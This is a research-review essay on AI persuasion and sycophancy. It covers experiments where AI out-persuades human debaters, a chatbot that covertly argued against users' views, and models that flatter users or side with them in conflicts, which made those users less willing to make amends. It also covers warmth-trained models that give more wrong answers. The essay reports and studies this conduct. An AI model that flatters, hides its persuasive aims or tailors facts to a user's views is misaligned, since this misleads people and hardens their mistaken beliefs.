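Mollick said he did not know whether AI systems would be superhuman persuaders, but they now are in text conversations with strangers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. On political issues, AI moved opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. It also did 4.6 points better than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours.

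The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, which cut its messages from 294 words to about 55 and its fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

This is the best evidence that the volume of information gives AI its advantage. Short replies in *Just the Facts* worked as well as long ones, which fits less easily with this result, but they contained only about a third fewer claims, compared with two-thirds fewer here. People also enjoyed talking to the slowed-down AI less and felt less understood by it. These ratings fell about half as much as ratings of its arguments, so a pleasant manner may have played some part, though probably a smaller one.

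AI also raised more money than human canvassers in one experiment. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a British fundraising firm each asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and Claude raised 21.3 pence more. People rated Claude as more empathetic, enjoyable and informative than the canvassers. Claude was instructed to share concrete facts about what donations achieve, and the experiment could not separate the effect of those facts from the effect of its manner.

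Most of AI's effect on people's political opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

### Persuaders that hide

Mollick worries most that persuasive AI will be everywhere and "we won't be able to tell." People might fail to notice that they are talking to an AI, or that it is trying to persuade them.

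Knowing that the persuader is an AI does not seem to protect people much. Participants in the debates with GPT-4 correctly identified it about three times out of four, and it was still persuasive. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the conversations about conspiracy theories also work when people think the AI is human. Requiring every chatbot to identify itself might be worthwhile for the sake of honesty, but it would probably not make chatbots much less persuasive.

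Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the best test of a chatbot with a hidden purpose, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the last used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

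Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a long argument about politics.

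This is strong evidence against the idea that a popular assistant could quietly steer its users' politics over a couple of months. A one-point shift could still matter in a close election if a chatbot had hundreds of millions of users, but the company would be taking a large risk of exposure for a small effect. The research on information density would also predict this result, because a chatbot that waits for a subject to come up, and has to be discreet when it does, cannot make dozens of claims about it.

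The experiment is less reassuring about the persuaders Mollick describes. Vendy hides its goal but brings up lemonade without waiting for the visitor to mention it. A sales chatbot can raise its subject in every conversation, with people who came because they were already thinking of buying something. It also needs to influence only one immediate decision, so it matters less if the effect fades within months. Covert selling could work much better than covert political persuasion, and the donation experiment gives some reason to expect that.

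Mollick also asked how many persuasive bots were already at work undetected. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is still no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. A successful hidden campaign might leave no evidence, so the lack of evidence cannot rule one out. But the covert chatbot's tiny effect suggests a simpler explanation, that people are much harder to persuade when they have not agreed to a conversation.

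## What a flattering personality does to the people who use it

Mollick's example of people rewarding manner over quality is a single vote on LM Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and pick the better one. A visitor asked for a riddle with the answer 3.145. A private version of Meta's Llama-4 Maverick won with a nonsensical riddle in a long reply full of emoji and flattery ("A very nice challenge!"), beating a boring riddle from Claude Sonnet 3.5 that worked. The Maverick that Meta released to the public answered the same prompt very differently, which Mollick takes in One Useful Thing as a sign that companies can turn a personality up or down.

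Companies had a reason to try, because a high rank on LM Arena had become something to boast about. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the top score would have been about two standard errors too high by chance. In one experiment, training on the site's data also raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they drew on records of two million votes.

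Singh and colleagues did not separate a reply's manner from its quality, so their results cannot confirm Mollick's explanation. The riddle shows only that one voter preferred appealing nonsense, perhaps because they enjoyed the tone or because they assumed the longer answer was right without trying to solve the riddle. Researchers have to vary manner on purpose to find out how often it outweighs quality and how it affects people afterwards.

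### Approval in a quarrel

The persuasion experiments tested whether a model can change people's minds, but a flattering model is more likely to strengthen the views they already hold. Studies that measure only average opinion can miss this effect completely. If supporters of a policy move from 70 to 75 on a 100-point scale and an equal number of opponents move from 30 to 25, the average stays at 50 even though the two sides are ten points further apart.

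Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, looked for this kind of hardening in personal conflicts. They first compared 11 models with human advisers on 3,027 requests for advice, and reported in *Science* that AI "affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans". The 49% is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. In a table in the October 2025 preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), human advisers affirm the user 39% of the time and the models average about 87%, a gap of 48 points. The models therefore affirmed users more than twice as often as the human advisers did.

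Those rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done. Depending on the model, 57% to 86% of replies did neither. Across all replies in the table, the models explicitly approved in about 25% and the humans in 12%, while the models explicitly disapproved in about 3% and the humans in 19%. The gap therefore comes at least as much from the models disapproving less often than humans as from their approving more often.

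The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer in the wrong. The GPT-4o version tested was from November 2024, five months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. It already affirmed users in 91% of its clear replies to requests for advice, and several other companies' models had similar rates.

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments on people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from Reddit and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified, and to be polite in both cases. The preprint covered 1,604 people, and the published paper added a second imagined-dilemma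 experiment with 801 more, for a total of 2,405.

| Effect of approval compared with criticism (seven-point scales) | Imagined dilemma, 804 people | Imagined dilemma, 801 people | Real conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair covered apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smaller in real conflicts, where people had far more information about the situation than the model had. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

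People also liked the approving model better. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it somewhat more and, in the real-conflict experiment, were 13% more inclined to use it again. Few seem to have noticed any bias. In the preprint, 7% of the people who had talked with the approving model spontaneously called it objective or fair, compared with 8% for the critical model.

In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in two styles, one warm and human and the other neutral and machine-like. The style made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply took their side did. This bears on Mollick's argument because it is evidence against the power of personality if the word means only a friendly tone, but evidence for it if the word includes a habit of agreeing with people.

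The experiments had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show how much approval hardened people's views and how much criticism softened them. The comparison was also severe, since models rarely treat a user's behaviour as "morally unacceptable", and it is not surprising that people preferred the approving model.

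### How agreement hardens a view

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that short political conversations with a validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a challenging chatbot had the opposite effect. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, the control group in the first experiment talked with the chatbot about owning cats and dogs. People who talked with the validating chatbot also rated themselves more highly on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They considered that chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased.

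The third experiment separated two things a sycophantic model does. Some chatbots offered facts supporting the person's side of the issue, while others validated the person without offering any facts. The one-sided facts accounted for the change in attitudes, and the validation accounted for people's enjoyment. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the link in Mollick's argument between liking a model and being influenced by it, and the two had different causes. The result is also consistent with the persuasion research, in which information accounted for most of the persuasion. Enjoyment could still matter indirectly by bringing people back for more one-sided facts.

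True facts can mislead even a listener who reasons perfectly. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) describe sycophancy as a bias in what evidence people see. A sycophantic source draws its examples from the user's hypothesis rather than from the world, as an honest source would.

Suppose someone is trying to guess a rule that picks out numbers from 1 to 100. The true rule is "even numbers", but the person thinks "multiples of four" is equally likely and mentions it to a chatbot. The chatbot then gives three examples of the true rule that also fit the person's guess, 8, 40 and 72. There are 25 multiples of four and 50 even numbers, so if the person assumes the examples were picked at random, each one seems twice as likely under the wrong rule (1/25) as under the right one (1/50). After three examples, the odds favour the wrong rule by 8 to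 1, and the person's confidence in it has risen from 50% to 89%. An honest source that picked even numbers at random would have exposed the mistake about seven times in eight, because at least one of the three would not have been a multiple of four.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea in a rule-guessing game. Among 105 people who played with an ordinary GPT model with no instruction to flatter, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first round and the third, though the change varied widely from person to person.

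### Training a model to be warm

A friendly tone did not affect people's judgement in the Reddit dilemmas, but the researchers kept the substance of the replies the same. Companies that train a model to sound warmer may change the substance as well. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the model's replies in real conversations in a warmer style, while trying to preserve their content, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the results.

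The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions with known answers. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and 4.9 on general trivia, with an average increase of 7.4 across four tests. The paper's summary gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap between the warm models and the originals widened to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

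The researchers also retrained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining itself was not to blame. The warm models had not simply become less capable either, since all but the smallest performed normally on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested models, not users, so their results don't show whether anyone believed the wrong answers. But the results suggest a simpler explanation for the April failure than OpenAI's account of its reward signals. A company might make a model more sycophantic by making it friendlier, without rewarding agreement. A warm manner could then influence people by changing what the model tells them, even if the manner itself has no direct effect.

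### How much flattery people want

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the best evidence against the more alarming conclusions. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Each person said which way they were leaning, then either talked with a chatbot or went straight to the decision. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking with it moved people away from that leaning, and their choices ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than the choices of people who didn't chat.

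Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the opposite. The likely explanation for the result is that a chatbot that mostly agrees with people still brings up things they had not considered. Talking to it made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. A second chatbot, instructed to be more sycophantic, weakened the benefit but still did not push people further apart than no chat did.

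These findings are compatible with those on personal conflicts, because a flattering adviser can be worse than a critical one but better than none. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering adviser with no adviser, while Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering adviser with a critical one. People probably also have less pride at stake in an investment exercise than in a quarrel with a friend. The results on decisions are more relevant to everyday use, where people who didn't ask ChatGPT would often ask no one, but they don't cover the situations in which flattery seems most dangerous.

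People also found the more sycophantic version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas: an objective one that put accuracy before agreement, two that were sycophantic to different degrees, and the model's default. When a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer, the objective persona was right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the most sycophantic 9%. In discussions of public policy and feedback on emails, people nevertheless rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Here too, they rated the sycophantic personas no higher than the default.

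The personas made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions, although the objective one was more likely to reduce their confidence. With only about 50 people per persona in each study, Naveed and Fain could have missed moderate effects. Still, both studies suggest that people dislike being contradicted more than they want praise, and that current models already flatter them about as much as they would like. In OpenAI's April 2025 A/B test, however, users preferred the more flattering version of GPT-4o, though it also differed in other ways.

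People may also distinguish between kinds of flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Participants thought well of excited chatbots and badly of obsequious ones, and had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. This fits the mockery of April 2025, when the praise was blatant. It also suggests that a model could keep agreeing with everybody and draw few complaints if it dropped the compliments. However, the participants were reading someone else's conversation, and flattery is easier to see through when it is aimed at another person.

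### Evidence from ordinary use

Most of these conversations lasted only minutes, whereas many people talk with ChatGPT daily for months. In research published in March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. In the month-long study, researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversations participants had, but participants chose how much to talk beyond a daily minimum, so heavy use may have caused the loneliness or resulted from it.

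Mollick cites research by his colleague Stefano Puntoni and co-authors on companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. He reports that early chatbots could harm mental health but more recent ones reduce loneliness, although many people do not find AI an appealing alternative to human company. This need not conflict with the findings of OpenAI and MIT, because a chat may relieve loneliness for a while even if the people who chat most are the loneliest. Neither line of research separates the effect of flattery from that of other things a chatbot offers, such as being available at any hour.

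OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At the 900 million weekly users that Conlon and Schwardmann cite for February 2026, those rates would mean about 630,000 and 1.35 million people. Researchers at Georgetown University have questioned the method, and anything so rare is hard to measure. A detector that wrongly flagged just one healthy user in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% from errors alone. The estimates also don't establish causes, because people with psychosis or mania use ChatGPT like everyone else.

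Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality. An average can therefore hide a much higher rate on particular subjects. Few spiritual claims can be checked against facts, so there is little basis for a model to disagree. A person who believes they are a prophet is also likely to raise this subject.

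None of this evidence shows that the April update harmed anyone. OpenAI and MIT published their research before the update, OpenAI's estimates date from six months after it, and Anthropic studied a different company's model. The update was live for less than a week, which gave loneliness or dependence very little time to develop. However, a single bad reply to a person in crisis could do immediate harm.

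### Losing GPT-4o

GPT-5's replacement of GPT-4o on 7 August 2025 was a better test of Mollick's comparison with a friend. Many users protested that they had lost a model they were fond of, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Some users campaigned again, under the slogan "keep4o", before OpenAI withdrew the model permanently in February 2026.

The comparison with a friend fits these protests better than it fits the reaction in April, when many people treated the change as a joke. Users complained in April that the model had become too flattering, and in August that its successor was too cold. Some of them were surely different people, but the two complaints are consistent if users were reacting to a sudden change in something familiar. People also protest when a company redesigns software they rely on for work, so part of the anger may have had little to do with friendship.

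It is also unclear how many people felt this way. When OpenAI announced the final withdrawal, it said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the attachment, because free users could no longer choose the model and others may have given it up reluctantly in August. Even so, Mollick's description, which he applied to users in general, seems to fit a small, devoted minority much better than the hundreds of millions who moved on to the next model.
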